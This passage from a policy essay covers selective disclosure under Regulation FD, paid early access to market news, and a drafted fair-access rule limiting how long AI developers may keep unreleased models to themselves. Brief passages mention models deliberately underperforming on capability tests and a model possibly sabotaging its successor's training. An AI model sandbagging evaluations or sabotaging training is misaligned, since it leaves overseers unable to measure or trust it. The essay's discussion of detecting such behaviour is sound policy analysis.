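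The growth of meetings is compatible with the evidence that the rule worked. Analysts' published reports lost much of the value that came from private tips, but funds could go directly to managers. Bengtzen reports that, according to the head of corporate access at one large bank, banks began introducing large clients to managers once analysts could no longer give those clients inside information. Private information that had sometimes reached the public through an analyst's report might now stay with the fund that paid for the meeting.

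Some investors may be getting more than harmless details. Managers have more latitude in conversation than in writing, because the SEC accepts that an impromptu answer to an unexpected question can be an honest mistake, but doesn't extend this to prepared statements. No independent party checks whether an answer was material. If only two people heard it and neither reports a slip, the company may never correct it. Investors can also speak to divisional managers, whom the rule often doesn't cover. Some analysts told Soltes that they preferred speaking to these managers, who know more and are less polished.

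A dishonest executive could exploit the deadline for corrections. Suppose a company plans to announce poor results on Wednesday morning, and on Tuesday an executive tells a favored fund, which sells its shares. If asked, the executive can call the remark a slip that Wednesday's announcement corrected within 24 hours. The disclosure breaks the rule because it was intentional, but the SEC would have to discover the conversation, establish what the executive said and prove that the disclosure was deliberate.

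The cases the SEC had brought by early 2017 suggest that it rarely discovers careful offenders. In every one, according to Bengtzen, the share price or trading volume moved noticeably, or analysts passed the information on to others. The SEC had never acted against a company whose favored investor kept quiet and traded slowly. The enforcement record doesn't show whether such cases are rare or just go undetected.

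Fines are small compared with the sums that managers can give away. In 2003 the drug company Schering-Plough paid $1 million and its chief executive $50,000 over private remarks to investors about poor results. Bengtzen estimates that two large investors who heard the news early avoided losses of at least $67.6 million by selling first. The estimate assumes that they sold at the average price over the period, since their actual trades are not public. The investors paid no penalty. A manager who hopes that grateful investors will support a pay rise might be willing to risk a $50,000 fine, especially if the company reimburses it.

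Other costs may deter companies more. One study that Bengtzen cites found that a company's shares fell by about 4 percent on average in the four days after the SEC announced a case against it. For a company worth $5 billion, that is a loss of $200 million. But the study's sample was very small. The loss also fell on all the shareholders, who had not made the selective disclosure.

Bengtzen proposes making these favors visible. A company that accidentally gives someone material news early can now correct the mistake with an ordinary press release that doesn't mention the earlier disclosure. Bengtzen would require it to report the mistake on a Form 8-K, and to tell shareholders each year how often it meets investors privately and why. If the reports named the recipients, a fund that benefited from three supposed accidents in a year would be harder to overlook. Companies would still decide what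 counts as material, so the proposal would expose careless managers more reliably than dishonest ones.

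## Judging proposals to sell early access openly

Investors already pay for private meetings with company managers, and some scholars would let companies sell early access to information openly. A company could sell it to anyone who paid a posted price, instead of having to tell everyone at once. An AI developer could sell early access to a new model the same way, and firms that didn't pay would get the model, like everyone else, on a later date.

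### A market in early disclosure

In *Making a Market for Corporate Disclosure* (2018), law professors Haeberle and Henderson proposed letting American listed companies sell early access to their news. A company planning to publish news at 2 p.m. could sell it seconds, minutes or even hours earlier, openly and on the same terms to every buyer. They expect demand from high-speed traders and investment funds, but also from news outlets, corporate watchdogs and politicians. Within a few hours, the company would have to release whatever it had sold to the public. The SEC would have to repeal Regulation FD's ban on selective disclosure, but other disclosure requirements and insider-trading law would not change.

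Haeberle and Henderson think companies publish too little because they pay for extra disclosure, and risk lawsuits over it, while other people get the benefit. Suppose weekly sales figures would cost a retailer $40,000 a week to prepare. With no income from them, it would probably keep to quarterly reports. If 30 buyers would each pay $2,000 a week to see the figures three hours before everyone else, the retailer would take in $60,000 a week, and the public would get weekly figures it otherwise wouldn't have. Haeberle and Henderson expect that companies allowed to sell early access would publish more, more often and in more useful formats.

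They concede that the market might discourage outsiders from doing their own research, which could make prices less accurate overall. Traders might also pay a lot for facts that are useful to nobody else. This second problem could be large, because a fund will pay $2,000 for a sales figure that lets it take $5,000 from slower traders, even if the figure improves no one's decisions.

A posted price also doesn't guarantee many buyers. In the earlier trading example, one informed trader made more than two did combined. The seller would therefore earn most by charging just under the single trader's $100,000. Only one firm would buy early access at that price, even though anyone could, because only a sole buyer could recover the money. The rule that the public must get the news within hours would at least keep that firm's advantage short.

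### Advance access that regulators tolerated

Markets in early access already existed when Haeberle and Henderson wrote. Bullard describes how news wires sold high-speed traders advance access to earnings surprises, accounting corrections and other news that moves prices. The New York Attorney General called this "Insider Trading 2.0" but brought no cases, and instead reached voluntary agreements in which the wires suspended the practice. Bullard also presents evidence that credit-rating agencies may have sold early access to rating announcements.

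Bullard argues that these sales broke insider-trading law because the sellers breached a duty by passing on confidential news. The SEC took no action against them. US authorities prosecuted traders who bought stolen announcements from hackers, but traders who bought early copies from the newswires were not taken to court.

Bullard argues that the SEC tolerates insider trading in organized markets and prosecutes only individuals whose stories send a clear message. Being the first to trade on news takes expensive equipment and a lot of capital, so the same few firms will be first even if everyone receives the news at the same time. Banning early sales would therefore change how those firms get the news, but not who profits from it.

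This is an inference from the SEC's silence, which could also reflect a staff shortage or doubts about winning in court. The argument that the same firms always win is also much stronger for short leads than for long ones. An ordinary fund can't beat a high-speed trader by a thousandth of a second, but it could easily act within an hour if it had the news.

### Two seconds' notice of consumer confidence

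The University of Michigan surveys American households about the economy, and its index of consumer sentiment can move the whole stock market. From 2007 the news company Thomson Reuters paid the university more than $1 million a year for the right to distribute it. Thomson Reuters sent the figure to about a dozen high-speed clients at 9:54:58 a.m. and to its other customers at 9:55:00, and the university posted it online at 10:00. Each high-speed client paid over $6,000 a month (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017, *Early peek advantage*). Thomson Reuters dropped the two-second head start in July 2013 under pressure from the New York Attorney General.

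Hu and colleagues studied trading in futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, around 54 releases from January 2009 to June 2013. In the second beginning at 9:54:58, traders exchanged 2,855 contracts on average, compared with 87 in an ordinary second. The first 200 milliseconds of that second accounted for 89 percent of its price fall on days with bad news and 85 percent of its price rise on days with good news. Prices showed no significant further movement after 9:55:00, when other customers got the figure, so anyone who traded then did so at a price that already reflected the news.

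They tested whether the early tier caused this speed by comparing the index with two monthly surveys of business managers, the results of which everyone received at the same time. If a price keeps moving in the same direction after the first second, it had not yet fully reflected the news. The table shows how much further the price moved over the next four seconds after a typical surprise, in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

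| Survey | While Michigan had an early tier | After it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan consumer survey | −0.44 | 0.87 |
| Managers outside manufacturing | 3.07 | 1.19 |

The slow movement in the Michigan row appeared only after Thomson Reuters ended the early tier. It rose by 1.31 points while the comparison survey's fell by 1.88, a statistically significant difference of 3.19 points. Volatility also died down faster while the early tier existed.

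The size of the effect is less certain than this suggests, because the market's reaction to all these surveys shrank by around 80 percent after mid-2013. As a share of the first second's reaction, later movement rose from about zero to 58 percent for the Michigan survey and from 36 to 89 percent for the survey of managers outside manufacturing. These increases are similar, although the change for the Michigan survey still differs clearly from that for the survey of manufacturers. The early tier probably did make prices adjust faster, but only by a few seconds, and hardly any investment decision depends on having a price that is a few seconds more current.

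Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary investors lost little. They estimate that the early clients together could have made at most $21,208 per release from orders others had left standing in the futures market. Many investors had already withdrawn by then, and the number of contracts on offer near the current price fell from 11,417 to 3,912 in the five minutes before the early release.

However, a dozen clients together paid at least $72,000 a month, at $6,000 each, which is far more than they could have made from those orders, even with two releases a month. They presumably expected to profit in other markets too, or valued the rest of the data feed. The reassuring conclusion also assumes that investors knew about the early release and could avoid trading during it. High-speed traders knew, because Thomson Reuters advertised the service to them, but most other people learned of it from news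 reports in June 2013.

In *Tiered Information Disclosure*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied shares instead of futures and were more worried. They used data from 2008 and 2009 that identified trades by 26 high-speed firms, but not which of them had bought early access. They estimated that the firms made $41,637 from the two-second window in 118 stocks, and about $2.5 million across more than 7,000.

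The larger figure is probably much too high. It roughly equals the average profit per stock multiplied by 7,000, but more than 97 percent of the profit came from 40 large companies, and the market doesn't contain thousands of companies that size. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues left out futures, and their data missed some high-speed firms. Their evidence shows that early access was profitable, but they inferred the harm to other traders from theory rather than measuring it directly.

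### Early delivery of SEC filings

The SEC accidentally gave paying subscribers early access to company filings. Companies file reports through its EDGAR system, and a contractor sent copies to subscribers, who were supposed to receive them no sooner than the SEC posted them online. Fortune (2014) reported that about 40 companies subscribed, at around $1,500 a month, and that none of the money went to the SEC.

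In *Run EDGAR Run*, Rogers, Skinner and Zechman (2017) examined filings in which company insiders report their own trades. In an earlier version of the study, 57 percent of the 4,782 filings reached subscribers first (summarized in Alpha Architect, *Run EDGAR Run*, 2015). Their average lead was 10 seconds (Chicago Booth Review, *How high-frequency traders get an edge*). When subscribers had a lead, prices and trading volume began to move about 30 seconds before the public posting, presumably because some leads were much longer than average. When they had none, most of the reaction came at the moment of posting. It is therefore hard to attribute the early movement to rumors, which should have affected both groups of filings.

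The gap between buying and selling prices also widened before the posting, which raised costs for anyone trading then. The SEC agreed to remove the subscribers' advantage, but its first changes didn't fully work. According to an abstract reposted by beSpacific, in November 2014 subscribers were still getting about 37 percent of filings early.

In *How Quickly Do Markets Learn*, Jackson, Jiang and Mitts (2014) studied many kinds of filings, using random variation in the delay, which ranged from a few seconds to several minutes. Each 100 seconds of delay offered subscribers a profit of six to nine basis points, or $600 to $900 on a $1 million position. Prices took five to six minutes to reflect even half of the news. A computer can act on a single number like the Michigan index almost instantly, whereas a filing takes longer to interpret.

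Jackson and colleagues also found that ordinary investors reacted to filings without knowing that others had already traded on them. When the delay exceeded 100 seconds, 20 to 30 percent of the price movement after the public posting reversed over the next four days, so investors who bought on the news tended to overpay. There was no such reversal with shorter delays. An openly advertised early tier would reduce this harm because investors would know that the news was old.

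*Trading Against the Random Expiration of Private Information* (Jiang, Jackson and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the study, found that traders who could expect a longer head start waited longer before their first trade and traded more patiently, so prices adjusted more slowly. The fast pricing after the Michigan releases is therefore poor evidence for early tiers that last hours, let alone months.

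### Selling early access to an AI model

A posted price would make it harder for a developer to reward its friends. A security start-up that Anthropic had left off its list of partners could find out what access cost, and a reviewer who had criticized the last model could buy early access to the next one. The price would also give outsiders some evidence of how much early access is worth, which they now have to guess. This works only if the developer actually charges everyone the posted price.

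Early buyers can also help pay for what they use. A dozen clients at $6,000 a month would have brought Thomson Reuters about $860,000 a year, most of the minimum it paid for the Michigan index. Fees for early access to a model could likewise help pay for training it. But if the developer would have built the model anyway, the fees only add to its profit.

The comparison with company news is weakest on harm. When high-speed traders received the Michigan index two seconds early, other investors could protect themselves by not trading during those two seconds. An accounting firm can't stop competing for six months because its rival has a better model. The traders also competed away their advantage almost at once, since they were all trading on the same number. Firms that use a model for different work may all keep their gains until its public release.

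A single price for all buyers favors large firms even if everyone can borrow the money. If early access saves 1 percent of payroll, a bank with a $500 million payroll saves $5 million, while a start-up with a $5 million payroll saves $50,000. At a price of $400,000, only the bank would save more than it paid. Charging by use, with no minimum, would let the start-up buy access too, though large firms could still outbid it if the developer were short of computing power.

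The developer would also have a reason to delay the public release. Every input in this example is an assumption:

- The model is ready for the public today, and each month of delay costs the developer $30 million in public sales, after expenses.
- Only 50 firms could make use of a one-month head start, and each would pay $400,000 for it.
- With a longer head start, 100 firms could finish whole projects, and each would pay $500,000 a month.
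- If a rival releases an equal model after three months, the head start is worth nothing from then on. Customers also begin to leave, which raises the cost of delay to $50 million a month.

| | One month | Six months, no rival | Six months, rival after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-tier income | $20 million | $300 million | $150 million |
| Lost public sales | $30 million | $180 million | $240 million |
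| Developer's gain or loss | −$10 million | +$120 million | −$90 million |

Under these assumptions, a one-month delay loses money, but a six-month delay is profitable unless a rival catches up. If the developer expects the rival after three months, its best choice is to shorten the delay to three months, sell early access during that time, and then release the model to everyone. It would take in $150 million from early access and lose $90 million in public sales, so it would still gain $60 million by delaying.

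The developer's calculation also leaves out what other people lose by waiting. If the public would gain $40 million a month from the model, beyond what it pays, a six-month delay costs the public $240 million, twice the developer's gain. Early buyers may gain more than they pay in fees, but some of that gain will be business taken from firms without the model.

Haeberle and Henderson avoid most of this problem by requiring publication within hours. A limit of one month would do the same in this example, since the developer would earn more by releasing the model immediately. But if the model has to wait anyway, say for a month of safety testing, the developer loses no public sales by selling early access, and the whole $20 million is a gain. It would have a financial reason to prolong the testing, though.

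A fund that buys early access may also learn how good the model is before other investors do, unless the developer publishes its test results on the day early access begins.

Charging a high price wouldn't keep a dangerous model away from criminals. A gang that expects to extort $5 million with a model's help would pay $400,000 for it, while a hospital's security team might not have the money. The developer would therefore have to check buyers before selling them early access. These checks would bring back some of the discretion that posted prices were meant to remove, because the developer could reject a critic on security grounds and keep its reasons secret.

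## Drafting a fair-access rule for unreleased models

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, so Regulation FD now limits what its executives may tell investors in private. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Investors probably care about the delay because Anthropic's future sales depend on new models. Anthropic was free to tell nobody about it, but if an executive had knowingly told a fund manager on the Friday before the announcement, the company would have had to tell the public at the same time.

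Anthropic can give most of its partners such news without publishing it. Apple and the Linux Foundation are neither brokers nor investment managers, and the rule doesn't cover ordinary conversations with business partners. It doesn't cover government agencies or testers such as METR either. JPMorganChase is different because it owns a brokerage, and the rule also covers a broker's associates, including companies under the same ownership. A briefing for the bank's security team would probably fall under the rule, even if nobody on the team trades. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic before it went public. If they still hold shares, the rule covers them only when Anthropic could reasonably expect them to trade on the news.

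A confidentiality agreement removes the duty to publish. Suppose Anthropic gives a bank a three-month preview of a model under a contract that requires secrecy. Anthropic may then tell the bank the release date and the test scores without telling anyone else. Insider-trading law determines whether the bank may trade on this information.

Regulation FD has other gaps. A developer that has no listed shares and files no reports with the SEC may brief any fund, and the fund can use what it hears to trade in listed companies that the new model threatens. The rule also covers only information about the company that discloses it. If an Anthropic executive told a hedge fund about a flaw that a restricted model had found in another company's software, the rule might not apply. Most importantly, the rule covers what a company tells people but not the tools it lends them. Even after Anthropic had published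 everything it told a fund, the fund could keep using a restricted model for another six months.

### Existing laws on internal use

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all deal with internal use to some extent. The EU law comes with a Code of Practice that sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply. The table is based on Kwon and Casper's analysis of the laws as they stood in January 2026.

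| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but it doesn't define key terms such as "extensively" | Yes, with the same undefined terms, and only within New York | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use. Systems built and used solely for scientific research are exempt |
| Regular reports | Confidential summaries of risk every quarter | Confidential summaries of risk every quarter | A safety framework. A detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market |
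| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report throughout the model's life |
| Main weakness | Nobody independent checks the summaries | Nobody independent checks the summaries | The developer decides which changes are big enough to need a new assessment |

The Code asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But this description is part of the model report, so a company that never sells a model may never have to write it. A proposed US federal law has a similar gap, because regulators could enforce it only when a developer released a system to outsiders.

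These laws aim to prevent catastrophes. None of them gives a customer or rival the right to use a model, or limits how long a developer may keep one to itself. They may even delay public access. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a risk report before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written while Anthropic was still holding back Mythos, warns that duties like this slow public release without slowing internal use. If the report delays a release by three weeks and capability doubles every three months, the insiders' lead grows by about 17 percent. The essay is tentative about whether such laws do more harm than good, but a fair-access rule should at least avoid the problem by starting its time limit before release.

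### A draft in eight clauses

The numbers in this draft are illustrative, and a legislature could change any of them without changing how the rule works.

1. **Developers.** The rule covers every developer with a restricted model above the capability threshold, whether or not its shares are listed.
2. **Threshold.** A restricted model is above the threshold if it leads the best public model from any developer by at least one month of progress, either overall or in cybersecurity, biology or AI research.
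3. **Clock.** The clock starts when anyone first uses the model for work other than testing it.
4. **Recipients.** The rule applies to outside users, and to the developer's own staff when they use the model for AI research, for investing or to compete with customers.
5. **Publication.** The developer publishes the model's existence, its test results, the outside organizations with access and the criteria for getting it. It does this before the first outsider gets access, or within 30 days of the clock's start if that is sooner.
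6. **Exclusions.** Testers and defenders may use the model for those purposes at any time.
7. **Time limit.** After 90 days, the developer either releases a safeguarded version or stops the uses listed in clause 4. Each extension lasts at most 90 days and requires new evidence.
8. **Decision-maker.** An independent civilian agency decides on extensions and publishes its reasons.

### Choosing the developers and the threshold

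Regulation FD covers companies according to their legal status, which makes sense for a rule that protects shareholders. But a customer who can't get a model is just as disadvantaged when the developer is unlisted. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small companies, but it would also exempt a well-funded start-up that sells nothing and uses its best model only in-house.

Computing power is easier to measure than capability, and a developer knows in advance how much a training run will use. But as methods improve, a fixed limit will miss more capable models. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, in two years a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with a ninth of the computing power and fall well below the limit. A threshold based on capability avoids this problem, but it requires good tests.

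The agency should compare an unreleased model with the best public model from any developer. Otherwise a company whose unreleased model was worse than a rival's product would have to release it, which would benefit nobody. One month of progress is a low threshold. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, it is about 2.4 points on the company's index. In October the rule would therefore have covered Model 4, which led Anthropic's best public model by 4.1 points, unless a rival was already selling something close to it. A three-month threshold would have missed Model 4. The agency should state the threshold in points and not raise it as progress speeds up, or developers could keep ever larger leads without being covered.

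Anthropic's index is its own, so the agency would need one that applies to all developers. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests using Epoch AI's index along with private tests that developers can't prepare for. The group also warns that developers might deliberately make their models do badly on such tests. Evaluators could train a copy of the model on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and use AI auditors to search the company's research for signs that it lowered the scores on purpose. Both methods require access inside the company.

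### Starting the clock and preventing relabeling

If the rule's clock starts at the public announcement, developers gain by keeping a model secret. Starting it at the end of training is better, but training increasingly has no clear end. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep adjusting an internal model because no customers depend on a stable version. The model's first use for real work is easier to date from the company's records, and that is also when the advantage begins.

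A developer could still try to reset the deadline by renaming the model every 80 days. To prevent this, the rule should attach each deadline to a level of capability instead of a name. Suppose a restricted model scores 170 when staff start using it on January 1, and the best public model scores 165. In March, the developer renames the model after more training raises its score to 173. By April 1, the developer must still release a version that scores 170 or stop using any model at that level. The later deadline applies only to the extra three points.

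The same test can detect a token public release, such as a small imitation of the internal model. The safeguarded public version may refuse dangerous requests, but it should score about as well as the internal model on everything else.

### Deciding who counts and what to publish

If the rule covered only outside partners, a developer could avoid it by entering its customers' industries. Covering all use by staff would go too far, since an employee who uses a restricted model to tidy a spreadsheet does little harm. The draft therefore covers the uses most likely to produce unfair profits or lasting power. Charnock and colleagues also define internal use by the task. They count using a model to build its successor as internal use, even if customers can also buy the model. Their definition therefore covers the staff version of a product, which may have fewer safeguards.

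Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish information about capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. This includes how internal models relate to public ones, how long the internal models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would report test scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

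They acknowledge that such reports could give away research strategy. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might also push its rivals to do the same. They propose publishing summaries and giving regulators and trusted outsiders the details in confidence. This works well for a safety regulator but is less useful to an excluded firm, which can't apply for access it has never heard of. Everyone who receives the confidential version also becomes another insider. The draft therefore makes partners' names and the criteria public, since these reveal little about how a model works.

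The public part should also include the share of computing power a company uses itself, so that outsiders don't have to rely on leaks to learn it. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which estimates that more than 70 percent of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. It also estimates that the company's own use was about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10 percent in the first half of the year. If these estimates are right, Anthropic is rapidly becoming its own biggest customer.

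### Protecting testing and defense

A rule that treated testers as favored customers could lead developers to invite fewer of them. But developers could also give a friendly bank early access and call it "testing". The exclusion for testers therefore has to depend on what they are allowed to do.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish between testers who can only send requests and read answers, testers who can see some of a model's internal workings, and testers with full access to its weights and training data. Deeper access allows more thorough tests but increases the risk of theft, tampering and leaked passwords. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts, some from AI companies, and had Google's support for the project, recommend giving each tester only what the test requires, for a limited time, under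 both technical and contractual controls. They recommend these limits for security, but the limits also help with fairness. If a bank can run only an agreed set of tests for two weeks, it can't easily use the model to analyze its investments.

Defenders should qualify for access based on how many other people their repairs protect. A bank that wants to secure only its own payment system could still qualify, as long as rival banks could apply on the same terms.

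### Setting the deadline and choosing who may extend it

With a doubling time of 3.2 months, the 90-day limit caps the insiders' lead at about 1.9 times, but one full extension would let the lead reach 3.7 times. The agency should review the limit regularly and shorten it if progress speeds up.

A fixed time limit can be too short for a dangerous model, so someone has to be able to extend it. Developers know most about their models but also profit from delay. Intelligence agencies understand cyber threats but may want to use undiscovered flaws themselves. Both should give evidence to the decision-maker without making the decision.

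In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the regulator AI needs to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft before they may carry passengers. Under this proposal, a government agency, or private organizations that the government licenses and inspects, would test models above a computing threshold. Officials could block a release only over risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, or automated research that makes these risks worse. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favoritism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds a proposal for evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators.

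The later essay also proposes letting the government block companies' internal training and use of models, under a defined process meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. Lifland still prefers this to letting companies judge their own risks.

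AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, points out that a hostile government can more easily abuse a rule based on judgment than one that sets the same numerical limit for every company. The draft reduces this risk by making the 90-day limit automatic. The agency needs to act only if it wants to extend a restriction, so an official who wants to favor one developer must give public reasons, which that developer's rivals and excluded customers can challenge. A government could still abuse the rule by refusing a justified extension, so developers would need a quick way to appeal.

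### Four strengths of rule

A legislature could adopt only part of the draft, or go beyond it. The rules in the table run from weakest to strongest.

| Rule | Advantage it removes | Advantage it leaves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish that the model exists and what it can do | Trading on secret facts about it | All the benefits of using it | Rivals learn what is possible and speed up |
| Offer access on equal terms to everyone who meets stated criteria | Favoritism among partners | The lead of staff and qualified firms over everyone else | More users mean more leaks and misuse |
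| Release a safeguarded version by a deadline | Most of the public's wait | The first 90 days, and use without safeguards | The developer rushes its safeguards |
| Bar use on a successor until the model has been public for a period | The use of a secret model to build the next one | Profit from other uses | Rivals abroad don't have to wait |

At a minimum, the rule should require developers to publish what their unreleased models can do, which takes little effort. Foreign governments and criminals would learn which abilities to aim for, but they already learn this from ordinary launches, and a developer can describe what a model achieved without revealing how.

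Equal terms are harder to offer when computing power is scarce. Suppose 200 firms qualify and the developer can fully serve only 50. It could choose 50 favorites, draw lots every month, or give each firm a quarter of the use it wants. Either of the last two options would stop the developer from using access to reward its friends. Sharing suits defenders who can each check their most important systems first, while a lottery is better if unfinished work is useless.

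The deadline for a safeguarded version helps ordinary customers most, but it also raises the most serious objection, that it would push developers to release dangerous models. To address this, Clause 7 never requires a release. A developer that can't make a model safe may keep it from the public indefinitely if it also stops using the model to make money or build its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly recommends that developers not delay release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

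Developers would still face some pressure to release a model before its safeguards are finished. A developer that loses $30 million for each month a model stands idle would save $30 million by releasing it a month too early. The agency would therefore need to test the safeguards before accepting that a release met the deadline. Developers could keep using the model for testing and defense in the meantime, so work on the safeguards could continue.

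A developer could also meet the deadline in name only, by charging $10,000 a question or allowing each customer three questions a day. One way to prevent this comes from AI Futures Project's plan to slow AI development, which would require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70 percent, to serve outside customers. That would nearly reverse Anthropic's present split, if the leaked estimate is right. A fair-access rule could set a much lower minimum, such as 10 percent of the computing power used to run the model. But the agency should also compare the model's price with the prices of older models. Otherwise, the developer could sell the whole 10 percent to one rich customer.

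### Waiting before a model may build its successor

Under the draft, a developer could still use a secret model for AI research for 90 days, long enough for it to help develop the next model. Amodei and Patel have each proposed a way to prevent this.

Amodei notes that companies have used AI to improve AI for years, for instance to write code that filters training data. Amodei wants to prevent a chain of models in which each builds the next without human involvement or understanding. Because the line between the two is hard to draw, Amodei proposes a delay. In the passage that Lifland quotes, a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to help improve future frontier models during a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

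Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future models. The Straits Times treats the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of the pressure to keep up with rivals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and asks readers to imagine that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

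Even that overstates the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them work 20 percent faster. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would take 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. With a 90-day wait, they lose 15. If the new model would double their speed, they lose 7 days and 45 days respectively. The rule therefore has a large effect only when AI greatly speeds up research, which is when progress is most dangerous.

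Lifland used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a wait, generously assuming that it applied to every small improvement from January 2027. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that even Anthropic's short experiment has some value.

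However, Amodei's waiting period does nothing for the public, because once it ends, the developer may use the model to build a successor without ever having released it. Patel likes the idea but would amend it so that "No model can be used to build its successor until" the public has had it for at least 90 days. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on January 1 and releases it on March 1. If Amodei's waiting period were 90 days, the developer could start using the model to build a successor on April 1. Under Patel's amendment, it would have to wait until May 30, and if it never released the model, it could never use it to build a successor.

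Patel expects the public period to help companies correct their models' faults, alert governments and the public to what AI can do, and prevent a dangerous concentration of power in the leading company. The last benefit is the most relevant to privileged access. A developer that wants its next model soon has to share the current one soon, so it has an incentive to narrow the gap between its own access and the public's.

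AdamYedidia finds the amendment persuasive but doubts that a public period without incidents is strong evidence that a model is safe to use for AI research. That doubt seems right, because customers don't give a model control of the computers on which a developer trains its successor. Even millions of harmless conversations are therefore weak evidence that the model wouldn't sabotage that training. The public period should supplement the company's internal tests, not replace them.

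Releasing models also helps rivals, including foreign ones that don't have to wait. They can use a public model for their own research or train on its outputs. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public release, but says the benefits probably outweigh it. Patel would let the public version refuse advanced AI research, which removes the most direct help, but a rival could still collect a million ordinary answers and train on those. AI Futures Project argues, on the other hand, that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, because they have less to copy or steal. Patel's rule would slow Chinese companies less than a secret waiting period would, because it lets them copy each model before its developer can use it to build the next.

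AI Futures Project proposes a stricter rule under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. If a developer released each model after two months, the public would have it seven months before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research. The rule is simple to state, but auditors would have to decide which activities count as AI research. The group would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, unless companies used them to evade the rule.

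Patel's version is the best addition to the draft for fair access because it ties the most valuable internal use to release. It should apply only to models that cross the threshold in AI research. A model that is better only at finding software flaws can't extend its developer's lead in the same way, and a 90-day wait would do little for the public.

### The draft applied to three cases

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol | Encryption weaknesses |
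|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation FD | Did not apply, because Anthropic was unlisted | Did not apply, because OpenAI was unlisted | Applied to Anthropic from November 19, but not to its talks with the government |
| Start of the clock | February 24 | OpenAI would have to report the date | First real work by the models that found the weaknesses |
| Publication | By March 26, 12 days before Anthropic's announcement | Before the first partner got access, with all the partners' names and the criteria | The models' existence and general ability in cryptography, but not the methods |
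| Early access | Defenders who met published criteria, with a way for others to apply | The same, with the government's approvals based on published criteria | Those who can replace the encryption, by a set date |
| Deadline | May 25. Anthropic would have needed an extension of one to three weeks before it released Fable 5 | 90 days after first use. The government would have to ask the agency for any extension | 90 days for versions that refuse code-breaking work, with a review of the secrecy every 90 days |
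| Patel's amendment | No work on a successor until Fable 5 had been public for 90 days | No work on a successor until 90 days after the wider release | The same wait for each model that crosses the threshold in AI research |

The draft would have changed the timing of Mythos only slightly, because Anthropic was already close to meeting the deadline. Patel's amendment would have had a much larger effect, because it would have barred Anthropic's staff from using Mythos Preview to help build its successors until about September. By then, the company had in fact trained several newer models.

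The draft rule works least well for the encryption case, because the valuable secret was a discovery. Releasing a model that refuses code-breaking work gives the public its other abilities, but hospitals still wouldn't know which systems to replace. To inform them, the agency would need its own cryptographers and the power to set a date for naming the affected algorithms, even if the intelligence services objected.

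## Limiting what people with access may do, and enforcing the limits

Even under the draft rule, insiders could have a model to themselves for up to 90 days, and testers and defenders could have it for longer. Everyone else's protection during that time depends on what people with access may do with it. Securities regulators face a similar problem with company directors, who can't do their jobs without learning secrets. The regulators let directors have the information but restrict their trading.

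### Making insiders wait

Manabat traces the duty to disclose inside information or abstain from trading to a 1961 SEC ruling about the brokerage firm Cady, Roberts. The duty works well for an engineer who knows a release date, since that secret lasts only until the launch. But under this rule, a developer's partners may trade again once the developer has published a model's test scores, even with the help of a model that nobody else can use.

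Companies seldom let employees decide for themselves whether they may trade. Many impose *blackout periods*, during which staff may not trade the company's shares, and require senior staff to get approval for each trade, known as *pre-clearance*. An AI developer could start a blackout when a model finishes training and end it after the launch. But Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October. If each one led to a two-month blackout, its staff could almost never trade.

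Blackouts can also give away secrets. If a company emails 50 engineers to stop trading accounting-software shares, they learn which industry the next model threatens. A compliance department can keep its list of restricted shares secret and answer each request to trade without giving reasons, though a refusal is still a hint. It would be simpler to let people with access hold only broad funds and to ban them from betting on AI. In *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), the law firm Debevoise advises companies to check whether their trading policies cover prediction markets.

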